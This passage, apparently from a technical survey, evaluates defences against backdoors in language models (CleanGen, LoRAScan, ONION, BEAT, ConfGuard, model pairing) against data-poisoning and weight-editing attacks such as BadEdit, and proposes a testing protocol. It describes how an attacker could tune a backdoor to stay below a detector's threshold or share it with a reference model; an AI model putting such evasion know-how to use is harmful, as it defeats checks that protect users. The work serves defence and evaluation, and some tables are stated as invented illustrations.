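Here $h$ is the internal state entering that part of the network. The matrix $A$ compresses $h$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands the result. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is unrelated to CleanGen's threshold. The defender can observe the compressed activations before they merge with the base model's much larger signal.

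For each place $m$ where the adapter attaches to the model, LoRAScan computes

$$s_m = M_m\log\left(1+\frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right)$$

where $M_m$ is the largest activation magnitude at any prompt token and $\bar a_m$ is the average over all prompt tokens. A maximum of 8 with an average of 2 gives 12.9. If every token has a magnitude of 8, the score is only 5.5. The formula therefore favours a high activation concentrated on a few tokens, which Obidov, Guo and colleagues expect from a trigger.

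Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it standardises the scores at those points, averages them and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. Monitoring every point instead reduced detection from 98.5% to 81.2%.

The FRR was much higher than the threshold was meant to allow. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts, but LoRAScan rejected 3.4% in the test. Real scores can have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and 40 general prompts may not represent the test inputs. LoRAScan also uses the same 40 prompts to select the attachment points and set the threshold, which may make clean scores appear more stable than they are.

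### Four detectors on the same backdoors

Obidov, Guo and colleagues compared LoRAScan with ONION, BEAT and ConfGuard on the 75 backdoored adapters from their tests of temperature search and CleanGen, using 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs. The table shows their results converted to FAR and FRR and averaged over the five language models.

| Detector | Harmful answers: FAR / FRR | Negative phrases: FAR / FRR | Refusals: FAR / FRR |
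|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 2.6% / 1.0% | 1.9% / 4.8% | 0.5% / 3.2% |
| ONION | 32.9% / 2.0% | 26.9% / 6.5% | 26.4% / 6.5% |
| BEAT | 66.2% / 0.6% | 80.9% / 5.6% | 99.9% / 10.5% |
| ConfGuard | 75.7% / 54.6% | 95.8% / 61.9% | 0% / 9.1% |

LoRAScan was the most consistent method, but the comparison favored it because the tests were designed around its own setting, low-rank adapters with access to their activations. Its developers ran the tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

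BEAT performed far worse here than in its original evaluation, where its AUROC exceeded 99.6%. Its near-total failure on backdoors that cause refusals is expected, because they do not make the model more willing to answer the probe. Its failure on backdoors that cause harmful answers is more surprising, since BEAT was designed for such attacks. It caught 94% of those triggered inputs on Llama 2 but only 3% on DeepSeek and 4% on OpenChat. DeepSeek already answered about a quarter of harmful requests without a trigger, which leaves less room for a trigger to change its behavior. But OpenChat answered only 4% of them without a trigger, so weak safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

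ConfGuard caught every triggered refusal, the kind of output that CleanGen often lets through. It can detect a stock refusal because the text is long and predictable, even if a second model also gives that text a high probability. Stock refusals probably also cause many of the false alarms in the harmful-answer test. The clean inputs in that test are harmful requests without a trigger, and a well-trained model refuses those in the same way.

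For negative phrases, ConfGuard flagged clean inputs far more often than triggered ones. This could be because the target texts are short. "You are stupid!", the insult in Min and colleagues' experiments, is too short to exceed the window, while a clean reply is often long enough to contain a run of near-certain tokens. But it is unclear why the FRR was 61.9% for these adapters and only 9.1% for the refusal adapters.

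Because ONION examines only the prompt, its false acceptance rate hardly depended on the attacker's goal. It was also the fastest, at about 14 milliseconds per input, compared with 30 for LoRAScan, 59 for ConfGuard and 163 for BEAT.

ONION looks much weaker in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where it caught only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the dataset. They used more triggers based on style and sentence structure, and a different criterion, counting a detection only when deleting the suspicious words turned the model's malicious output into a benign one. ONION's published FAR can therefore range from about 28% to 96% without either paper being wrong.

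### Comparing two models' embeddings

Model pairing, which Unnervik and colleagues developed for face recognition, compares how two models represent the same input. Each model turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. Embeddings from different models generally cannot be compared directly, so a single linear layer translates one model's embedding into the other's form. The detector then computes the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, and flags the picture if the similarity is too low.

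Like CleanGen, the method treats disagreement between two models as the warning sign. But the defender does not need to know which model is clean, and both may have backdoors as long as the backdoors differ. The models can also have different architectures. Training the translation layer used about 13,000 unlabelled pictures and took a few seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Unnervik and colleagues set thresholds to give three false rejection rates on clean pictures and tested ten combinations of model pair and trigger in which at least one model had a backdoor. On average, the false acceptance rate rose quickly as the false rejection rate fell.

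| FRR on clean pictures | Average FAR | Lowest and highest FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% to 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% to 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% to 12.8% |

For a million requests, 100 of which contain triggers, the strictest setting would refuse about 1,000 clean requests and miss 59 triggered ones. The loosest would refuse about 50,000 clean requests and miss four triggered ones.

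The trigger can also cause false alarms with clean models. When Unnervik and colleagues ran pictures containing the trigger through pairs of clean models, the detector flagged 13% to 31% of the pictures at the 5% setting. A flag on an unusual input therefore doesn't prove that either model has a backdoor.

These results do not show how the method would perform on language models. A face recognition model outputs an embedding, which is used to decide whether two pictures match. In a language model, similar embeddings of a prompt would not guarantee similar replies, because a backdoor could still alter a token much later in the text.

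### How training intensity changes detection

A detector's FAR also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute ConfGuard's signal to repetition of the target text during training. If 10% of 10,000 training examples carry the same target text, three passes through the data expose the model to that text 3,000 times, but to each clean example only three times. They cite earlier work in which a model was extremely likely to reproduce text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

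At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the same calculation gives 150 repetitions. The backdoor might still work, but the model could be less certain of each token. If it gave every token of a 20-token target a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding would produce the whole target every time, and sampling would do so about 67% of the time. ConfGuard would count none of those tokens because none has a probability above 0.99. A weight edit involves no repeated training examples, so this explanation does not apply to it directly.

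Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested the effect of training intensity on a related task, deciding whether a whole model has a backdoor. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, in three ways:

- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the data and stopped when the ASR reached 70%.
- Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, used half the learning rate and stopped at the same ASR.
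- Aggressive training poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

One study compared three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of a detector that looks for unusual statistics in the weights fell from 100% to 0% after aggressive training, which had moved the weights far from those of the backdoored models used to train the detector.

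The detectors that search for a trigger failed for other reasons. Conservative training lowered the model's confidence in the attacker's label, so even the right trigger looked less suspicious when the search found it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so nearby guesses didn't help the search find it.

These were not detectors of triggered inputs, so the figures do not apply to ConfGuard or LoRAScan. But they do show that a stronger backdoor is not always easier to detect. Unnervik and colleagues suggest that it should be easier to detect with model pairing, because a more effective backdoor should move the two embeddings further apart. Whether a stronger backdoor raises or lowers the FAR therefore depends on the signal the detector uses.

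Training a backdoor to weaken the signal a detector measures can also weaken the attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a backdoor with a penalty on the change in predictions that UNMASK measures. The attack success rate fell from 82% without the penalty to 6% with the weakest penalty they report. They tested this with one attack on one model, and a penalty that works against one detector may not change the signal another detector measures.

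To estimate the false acceptance rate realistically, a defender should plant several test backdoors in a copy of the model, with poisoning rates from well below 1% to 10% and both short and long target texts. The threshold should stay at the value set on clean inputs, because adjusting it for each test backdoor would use knowledge of the trigger that the defender will not have in practice.

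## Testing the defences on models whose weights were edited

The tests described so far mostly used backdoors planted through training data. There are few results for models whose weights were edited, and some studies that include both CleanGen and BadEdit never ran one against the other. CleanGen and most input detectors might work just as well after a weight-level attack, because they examine a model's inputs, probabilities or outputs, and their formulas don't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

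### How well BadEdit works without a defence

Testing a defence requires an attack that works. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues ran BadEdit on four models, using the original attack's settings. The table shows how often each model produced the attacker's output with and without the trigger, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Slanted opinions |
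|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 49% → 98% | 35% → 99% | 55% → 93% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 59% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 38% → 90% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 51% → 89% | 34% → 86% | 45% → 41% |
| Llama 3 instruct, 8 billion | 48% → 61% | 32% → 57% | 44% → 51% |

On the two small models, the trigger raised the ASR by 38 to 71 percentage points. On Llama 3 it raised the ASR by 6 to 25 points, and on Llama 2 it did not make slanted opinions more common. Worked examples in the prompt weakened the attack on Llama 2 further, and the trigger raised the ASR on film reviews only from 57% to 65%.

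Li and colleagues interpret the high rates without a trigger as a sign of remaining vulnerability. For film reviews, a simpler explanation is that the task has only two labels. In the benchmark's data-poisoning tests, an untouched Llama 2 chat model gave the attacker's label in 52% of cases, so an ASR of 61% on film reviews indicates a weak attack.

The benchmark paper attributes the decline to larger models having more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right values to edit. But the two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in their chat training. The experiments also kept BadEdit's default choice of layers, which may not suit the larger models, so an attacker who adapted the settings might do better.

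### CleanGen in the Lethe comparison

Chen, Sun and colleagues report much stronger edits in *Lethe* (USENIX Security 2026). In their tests, BadEdit had an ASR of 100% on Llama 2 7B for both film reviews and emotions in tweets. They compared their repair method, Lethe, with eight other defences on five models, using eight attacks. Three of the attacks edit weights: BadEdit and two based on the model-editing methods ROME and MEMIT.

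CleanGen was one of the eight other defences, but the paper reports no results for it on edited models. Chen and colleagues used the edited models only for classification and ran CleanGen only on chat and code generation, where all the attacks used data poisoning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence and with CleanGen.

| Model | Chat Backdoor | AutoPoison | VPI, chat | VPI, code |
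|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65% → 52% | 35% → 4% | 28% → 2% | – |
| GPT-J | 71% → 57% | 34% → 2% | 32% → 1.5% | – |
| Llama 1 | 54% → 9% | 47.5% → 1% | 38% → 2% | 43% → 0% |
| Llama 2 | 38% → 9% | 31.5% → 0.5% | 43% → 3.5% | 29% → 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% → 11% | 5% → 0% | 55% → 7% | 10% → 0% |

CleanGen worked well except against Chat Backdoor on the two GPT models. A poorly matched reference model could explain those failures, but Chen and colleagues do not name the reference models they used.

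Chen and colleagues probably ran the real CleanGen, but this is not entirely certain, because they describe it wrongly and do not say which code they used. Their review of earlier work says that CleanGen generates clean samples resembling the poisoned data in order to reveal anomalies, which it does not do. However, the paper classifies CleanGen as an inference-time defence, and the timings fit the real method. Inference took 9% to 23% longer with CleanGen than with a fine-tuned model that decoded normally. The paper also lists 104 to 109 minutes of training for CleanGen, which would make sense as the time needed to build a reference model.

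The defences could have been tested on edited models even when the task was classification, because a language model also writes a label as one or more tokens. Suppose BadEdit makes the target model almost certain of the label "Negative" for a glowing review. If a clean reference model gives that label a probability of 2%, the suspicion score is about 50 and CleanGen would replace the label.

### Speculative decoding on edited models

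Speculative decoding was the only purely inference-time defence that Chen and colleagues ran on edited models. The averages below cover five models and two classification tasks for each attack.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| ROME | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| MEMIT | 94.1% | 89.3% |

Speculative decoding preserves any backdoor by design, and it also did little against data poisoning in the same study. These figures are therefore not evidence that edited backdoors resist decoding defences in general.

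For MEMIT on DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate on tweets fell from 98% to 79% under speculative decoding. Exact speculative decoding should not lower the rate, and the fall is too large to be chance if the test used all 2,000 test examples in the dataset. The implementation may have been approximate.

The study's edited and poisoned models are also hard to compare. On tweets, the five models with CBA, a data-poisoning attack, classified 91% to 95% of clean inputs correctly. With BadEdit, a weight-editing attack, four of the five classified only 69% to 77% correctly. The difference may come from the training rather than the backdoor, since fine-tuning on poisoned data also teaches the model the task, while a small weight edit does not.

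### What the defence score hides

Chen and colleagues summarise each defence with a defence score, the harmonic mean of clean performance and the share of attacks that fail:

$$\text{DS} = 100 \times \frac{2\,(1-\text{ASR})\times\text{CDA}}{(1-\text{ASR})+\text{CDA}}$$

Clean data accuracy (CDA) is the share of acceptable answers in chat and the share of solved problems in coding. The score is high only if both parts are high, but it does not account for how the model performed before the defence.

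For example, AutoPoison had an ASR of only 5% on DeepSeek-R1, with a CDA of 93%, so the model scores 94 without any defence. CleanGen scores 96. Lethe scores 88 because it stopped the few remaining attacks but lowered the CDA to 79%. An effective defence can also score low if the model is bad at the task. On coding problems, CleanGen cut Llama 2's ASR from 29% to 1% without reducing the share of problems solved. Its score is only 24, up from 22 without a defence, because the model solved 13% of the problems.

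This also affects the overall ranking, in which CleanGen is in the 60 to 80 band and Lethe is in the band above. Applying the formula to each of CleanGen's results gives an average of about 89 for the 15 chat tests, but 77 when the three coding tests are included. Lethe's average also includes the classification tests, for which CleanGen has no results. The ranking is therefore no evidence of how CleanGen would perform on edited models.

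### CleanGen in BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM has the same gap. Li and colleagues tested seven defences only on data-poisoned models. They left weight-level attacks for future work because, they say, no public implementations of defences existed for those attacks. But CleanGen's public code does not require a particular kind of attack, so they should have been able to run it on an edited model.

The results on poisoned models are still useful as a comparison. The table averages results over five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each attack had two versions, one that made the model refuse requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking).

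| Defence | ASR, refusals | ASR, jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantization | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Temperature search | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% (as printed) | 42.2% |

The benchmark's comparison gives an undefended ASR of 96.1% for jailbreaking. But the five figures behind that average are identical to those for misjudged sentiment elsewhere in the paper, so they appear to be in the wrong place. The table above instead uses the jailbreaking results that the paper reports separately for the same model. With that correction, only CleanGen had a clear effect on jailbreaking, and the other defences' small apparent improvements disappear. Even the untouched model complied with 26% of triggered harmful requests.

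CleanGen's figure of 0.09% for refusals is also doubtful, so it is not good evidence that CleanGen stops them. Its five results range from 0.03% to 0.13%, but the pruning results fit a test set of 200 prompts, where a single success would give an ASR of 0.5%. The printed numbers may be fractions rather than percentages, in which case the ASR was between 3% and 13%. Min and colleagues report the same undefended ASRs for the same attacks, but between 11% and 67% with CleanGen.

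### A direct test of CleanGen on edited models

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports CleanGen's results on models it describes as edited. It compares a pruning method with seven other defences on five models. The paper tests four attacks, all of which make the model comply with harmful requests. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit the weights, while VPI and SleeperAgent use poisoned data. A reply counts as a successful attack only if one classifier labels it unsafe and another labels it as following the harmful instruction.

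| Model | BadEdit | JailbreakEdit | VPI | SleeperAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 80% → 46% | 74% → 37% | 88% → 35% | 87% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83% → 63% | 69% → 45% | 87% → 49% | 86% → 64% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 35% → 8% | 21% → 11% | 27% → 4% | 37% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73% → 38% | 28% → 21% | 88% → 58% | 83% → 35% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 73% → 65% | 24% → 6% | 78% → 65% | 82% → 65% |

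Averaged over the five models, CleanGen reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 69% to 44% for BadEdit and from 44% to 24% for JailbreakEdit, the two editing attacks. For the two poisoning attacks, it reduced the ASR from 73% to 42% for VPI and from 75% to 41% for SleeperAgent. The ASR was therefore still 64% of its original level for BadEdit, 55% for JailbreakEdit, 58% for VPI and 55% for SleeperAgent.

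CleanGen thus left many attacks intact on both edited and poisoned models. On four of the five models, BadEdit kept a larger share of its original attack success rate than either poisoning attack. This could mean that edits are slightly harder to suppress, but the attacks also differed in their triggers and strength, which could explain the pattern instead.

There is also serious doubt about whether the models in the BadEdit column were edited. The paper labels them "BadEdit" in its ASR results, but labels what seem to be the same models "Badnet" in its coding and general question-answering results. BadNets is a data-poisoning attack, and the paper gives both attacks the same trigger, "BadMagic". If the models were poisoned, JailbreakEdit would be the only editing attack in the comparison, and its undefended ASR was below 30% on three of the five models.

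JailbreakEdit also seems to have badly damaged one of the models, Gemma, which solved only 1% of the HumanEval programming problems with this backdoor. The other three backdoored versions solved 60% to 62%. A defender would have noticed the problem by running an ordinary coding test. With CleanGen, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

The quality of replies changed little in most other cases. For the models labelled BadEdit, the largest loss on MT-Bench was 0.36 points out of ten. Damage to the models from the defence therefore does not explain the high ASRs, but poorly chosen reference models may. The experiment used CleanGen's public code with default settings, and the paper does not name the reference models. A reference model built on Llama 2 would not have the right tokenizer for Gemma or Qwen.

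The results on Llama 2 chat can at least be compared with those in BackdoorLLM, where CleanGen left an ASR of 35% to 54% after five data-poisoning attacks with the same goal. The ASRs after the two editing attacks, 37% and 46%, are within that range. The attacker's goal and the reference model may therefore matter more to CleanGen than how the attacker planted the backdoor. To settle this, a test would have to vary one of these factors at a time.

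### Input detectors

None of these three works reports a detector's false acceptance rate on an edited model, so they do not show whether a detector would catch the triggered inputs that CleanGen fails to neutralise.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* argues that many inference-time detectors were built to find traces of backdoors in adapters and often fail on edited models. This is plausible for LoRAScan, which reads an adapter's activations and would have none to read if the attacker edited the base model. But the paper doesn't test any detectors, so it has no measurements to support the claim.

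The attacker's goal determines which other detectors are worth testing. BEAT checks whether an input weakens refusals, so JailbreakEdit is a suitable attack for it. RAP and STRIP check whether a label stays fixed when the input changes, which suits the classification version of BadEdit. ConfGuard would miss a one-word label however the attacker planted the backdoor, so a high FAR in that case would not measure the effect of editing.

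### A protocol for testing edited models

A fair test changes only the way of planting the backdoor and keeps everything else the same.

1. **Start from one clean model.** Make one copy with poisoned data and another by editing the weights, with the same trigger and target output. Keep an untouched copy as a control. If the poisoned copy also learns a task during fine-tuning, give the edited copy the same training on clean data before the edit.
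2. **Measure all three models without a defence.** Record the attacker's output with and without the trigger, along with clean performance. If the trigger has little effect, strengthen the attack before testing any defence, and try to give both backdoors a similar ASR.
3. **Run CleanGen with several reference models.** One should come from the clean starting model and another from an earlier generation with the same tokenizer. For the case of shared ancestry, fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and use it as the reference. Keep the fine-tuning data, threshold and prediction horizon the same throughout.
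4. **Run a detector suited to the target output.** Fix its threshold at an FRR of, say, 5%, and report the FAR both for all triggered prompts and for those on which the backdoor fired.
5. **Repeat the planting.** Make several poisoned and edited copies with different random seeds or examples, and report each copy's results as well as the average.

The control makes it possible to calculate how much of the backdoor's effect remains:

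$$\text{remaining effect} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}-B_{\text{def}}}{A_0-B_0}$$

$A$ is the ASR of the backdoored model, and $B$ is how often the clean control produces the attacker's output on the same triggered prompts. The subscript 0 marks rates measured without the defence, and "def" marks rates measured with it. A result of 0 means the defence has removed the backdoor's effect, and 1 means it has changed nothing.

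The following results are invented. The clean control produces the attacker's output on 2% of triggered prompts in every condition.

| Measurement | Poisoned | Edited, strong attack | Edited, weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without defence | 90% | 88% | 10% |
| ASR with CleanGen, clean reference | 6% | 24% | 5% |
| Remaining effect | 5% | 26% | 38% |
| ASR with CleanGen, reference with shared ancestry | 71% | 85% | 10% |
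| FAR at an FRR of 5% | 12% | 35% | 60% |

On the weakly edited model, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time without CleanGen. CleanGen lowers the ASR to 5%, but more than a third of the backdoor's effect remains. A reader who saw only the second row could wrongly conclude that CleanGen works best on this model. With 200 prompts, the fall from 10% to 5% would mean 10 successes instead of 20, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The strongly edited model has a higher ASR under CleanGen, but it is the better test of the defence because its backdoor works.

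The Gemma results in the direct test have the same problem. With CleanGen, BadEdit's ASR was 8% on Gemma and 46% on Llama 2, but the attack had succeeded on Gemma only 35% of the time without a defence. The paper does not report how often the unedited models complied with the same requests, so the attack's remaining effect cannot be calculated for either model.

The number of prompts needed depends on the difference the test should detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an ASR of 36% from one of 46%, a tester needs about 380 triggered prompts per model. A difference of five percentage points, such as 41% against 46%, requires about 1,500. For a detector, 1,000 triggered prompts give a margin of error of about two percentage points if the FAR is near 10%. The tester also needs about 1,000 clean prompts to set the threshold and another 1,000 to check it.

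Testing a defence on more prompts does not make up for testing it on only one backdoored model. In the direct test, which used about 700 prompts per model, CleanGen reduced BadEdit's attack success rate to 22% of its original level on Gemma but only to 89% on Qwen3. Five edited and five poisoned copies of each model would be a reasonable minimum to show whether the way a backdoor is planted makes a consistent difference.

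## Why a backdoor can survive a defence at inference time

A backdoor can survive an inference-time defence in two senses. It can remain in the model's parameters, which is always the case when the defence leaves them unchanged. It can also still produce the attacker's output while the defence is running, and only testing can show whether it does.

CleanGen cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the single-turn Chat Backdoor from 77% to 3%. If the operator switches CleanGen off, the ASR returns to 77%, because CleanGen acts only during decoding and leaves the backdoor in the weights. This is predictable without a test, so it is not evidence that CleanGen works badly.

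### Suppression leaves the backdoor in place

Min and colleagues point out that malicious behaviour can persist if someone disables or bypasses CleanGen. This can happen by accident. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with CleanGen, and another team copies the weights for an overnight job that uses ordinary decoding. The backdoor is active in that job. A third team might use the model to rank existing answers by their probability. CleanGen never runs there because the model generates no text, but a trigger can still change the ranking.

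Merging, which combines the parameters of several models, is less predictable than copying one. If the other models are clean, the merged model contains only part of the attacker's change, and the trigger may stop working.

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the new model probably won't learn the backdoor. But if the trigger is a common topic, the old model will produce the attacker's text during distillation and poison the new model's training data. Running CleanGen at that stage would remove much of this text. However, some forms of distillation train the new model on the old model's full probabilities, which CleanGen does not change.

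Suppression can still be enough if every output passes through the defence. Min and colleagues consider CleanGen an option when nobody can modify the backdoored model.

### Possible causes of failure

If the ASR stays high while CleanGen is running, a tester who knows the trigger can look for the cause by measuring the probability of the attacker's token in both models, with and without the trigger. The table shows invented values for one token, with CleanGen's threshold at 20.

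| Case | Target, no trigger | Target, trigger | Reference, no trigger | Reference, trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanGen works | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 490 |
| The output looks ordinary | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| The reference shares the backdoor | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Many tokens shift slightly | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| The attacker planned for CleanGen | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 16.7 |

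CleanGen can miss a backdoor whose output looks ordinary, because the reference model gives that output a fairly high probability with or without the trigger. A tester can confirm this by planting a second backdoor with the same trigger but a more unusual output. If CleanGen stops only the unusual output, the first backdoor survived because its wording was ordinary. Min and colleagues came close to this test with backdoors that produced insults or refusals. CleanGen stopped all the insults but left 11% to 67% of the refusals.

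If the reference model shares the backdoor, for instance through a common ancestor, it gives the attacker's output a low probability without the trigger and a much higher one with it. CleanGen should then work again if the tester replaces the reference with an unrelated clean model. An odd trigger phrase might also raise the probability in a clean model, so it helps to try the trigger on several unrelated models before concluding that the backdoor is shared.

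A defence can also fail because the part of the model's computation it measures does not clearly show the backdoor. CleanGen checks one token at a time. If a backdoor doubles the probability of 30 tokens in a reply, each scores about 2 and CleanGen keeps them all, although together they make the reply about a billion times as likely as it would be under the reference model. A tester can check for this by adding up the logarithms of the scores over each reply. If the totals separate triggered replies from clean ones but the individual scores do not, CleanGen is missing information that the probabilities contain.

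A backdoor sometimes leaves a trace in the model's activations. Min and colleagues compared a clean and a backdoored Llama 2 on inputs with and without a trigger, measuring how similar the hidden states of consecutive layers were. This similarity was disrupted in the early and middle layers of the backdoored model but stayed stable in the clean one. They saw this for a backdoor that produced insults and for one that produced refusals. A refusal that looks ordinary in the output can therefore come with an unusual pattern in the activations, which CleanGen does not examine.

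An attacker who expects a defence creates one of these conditions on purpose. In the last row of the table, the attacker has trained the backdoor to give its token a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.98. The token scores 16.7 and stays, whereas at 0.98 it would have scored 33 and CleanGen would have replaced it. To show that this training caused the failure, a tester needs to compare two backdoors with the same trigger and output, one trained normally and one trained to evade the defence, and find that only the second gets through.

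Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never test against an attacker who knows the defence. A low published attack success rate was therefore usually measured against attackers who made no attempt to avoid the defence.

### Why editing the weights does not explain a failure

Poisoned and edited models both have the backdoor in their weights, so this alone doesn't explain why a decoding defence fails on an edited model. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five models whose parameters contained backdoors, and it reduced the ASR to between 0% and 3%.

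Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in one copy of a model by poisoning its training data and in another by editing its weights, and both copies end up with exactly the same probabilities for every possible text. CleanGen uses only the proposed tokens and their probabilities, so with the same reference model it would compute the same scores and replace the same tokens in both. If it suppresses the poisoned backdoor, it must also suppress the edited one. So if CleanGen works on a poisoned model but fails on an edited one, the explanation must be a difference in the probabilities or in the reference model.

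Editing the weights could still make a failure more likely in practice. An attacker who holds the finished weights can compute suspicion scores against several likely reference models and adjust the edit until the scores fall below 20. Someone who only contributes poisoned data cannot check the victim's finished model, though they could test the attack on a similar one. An attacker could also edit a popular base model from which defenders later build their references. But testing in advance and sharing a backdoor with the reference model are also possible with data poisoning. In the only direct comparison so far, CleanGen left many attacks intact on both edited and poisoned models, and there was no clear sign that editing had an extra effect.

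The argument does not extend to defences that use activations, because two models can compute the same probabilities through different internal states. A detector calibrated on poisoned models could therefore miss an edited backdoor even if CleanGen stopped it.

### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside poisoned versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiments used three datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a phrase and a writing style.

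They also compared two ways of poisoning the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and a person checking the data would find no mistakes. This gave 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and attack type.

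For each combination, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs. In each of the four conditions they measured the margin $g$, which is the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the original label. With the model as the first letter and the input as the second (C for clean, P for poisoned, T for triggered), the total shift splits into three parts:

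$$g_{PT}-g_{CC} = \underbrace{(g_{CT}-g_{CC})}_{\text{trigger effect}} + \underbrace{(g_{PC}-g_{CC})}_{\text{weight effect}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The trigger effect is the change the trigger causes in a clean model, and the weight effect is the change the poisoned weights cause on a clean input. The interaction $I$ is the remainder, which appears only when a poisoned model receives a triggered input. The table gives the results for the three dirty-label attacks on Gemma with AG News, a dataset of news topics.

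| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 (89.1%) |

The interaction between the trigger and the altered weights accounts for at least 86.6% of the shift in all three attacks. A large share is to be expected, because a backdoor is by definition a behaviour that needs both. The measurement mainly confirms that the trigger had little effect on the clean model and that the poisoned model behaved almost normally without the trigger.

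The decomposition also shows how much of the shift CleanGen could detect. CleanGen compares two models on the same triggered input, so with the clean model as its reference, the difference in margins is

$$g_{PT}-g_{CT} = \text{weight effect} + I$$

For the style trigger this is 15.1, so the suspicion score of the attacker's label would be about $e^{15.1}$, or 3.6 million, times that of the correct label. CleanGen would replace the attacker's label as long as the clean model gave it a probability of 5% or less, which is likely when the clean model is confident of the right answer. This is only a prediction, because Zeng and colleagues did not test CleanGen, but nothing in these three attacks suggests that a token-level comparison would miss them.

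### Four types of internal feature

To find out which parts of the model produce the interaction, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of many learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$r \approx b + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $r$ is the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. A feature's contribution to the attack is $z_i$ multiplied by how much $w_i$ favours the attacker's label over the original one. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues kept the features, usually 60, whose contribution changed most between the clean model on clean input and the poisoned model on triggered input. They sorted these features into four types by their average activation in the four conditions. The table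 shows one example of each type.

| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features are nearly inactive until the poisoned model receives a trigger. Suppressed features contribute to normal behaviour, such as by supporting the correct label, and become inactive when the backdoor is triggered. Mixed features are active in ordinary use and usually become more or less active under attack. Poisoning has raised the activity of weight-modified features even on clean inputs.

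Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label combinations and made up 47% of the selected features overall. Mixed features were the most common type in all 27 clean-label combinations, at 46% overall, while interaction features made up only 21%. A clean-label backdoor therefore seems to rely more on features that the model also needs for normal work, so it is harder to isolate.

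The exact shares are doubtful because the results at different thresholds cannot come from the sorting rule as published. Under that rule, a stricter threshold can only move features out of the interaction type, but the interaction share for dirty-label attacks on Llama rose from 38% at the loosest threshold to 99% at the strictest. The finding that dirty-label attacks have the larger share of interaction features is more reliable, because it held at every threshold tested, on all three models.

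Zeng and colleagues use the contrast to explain why existing defences tend to work on only one type of attack. On Llama, CROW and a similar method called BEEAR left average ASRs of 16% and 17% for dirty-label attacks but about 90% for clean-label attacks. RepGuard, which tries to separate backdoor features from normal ones, left 92% for dirty-label attacks and 31% for clean-label attacks. These results fit the explanation, but the baseline is uncertain because the paper gives identical undefended ASRs for all three models in this comparison and different ones elsewhere.

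### Clamping features without changing the weights

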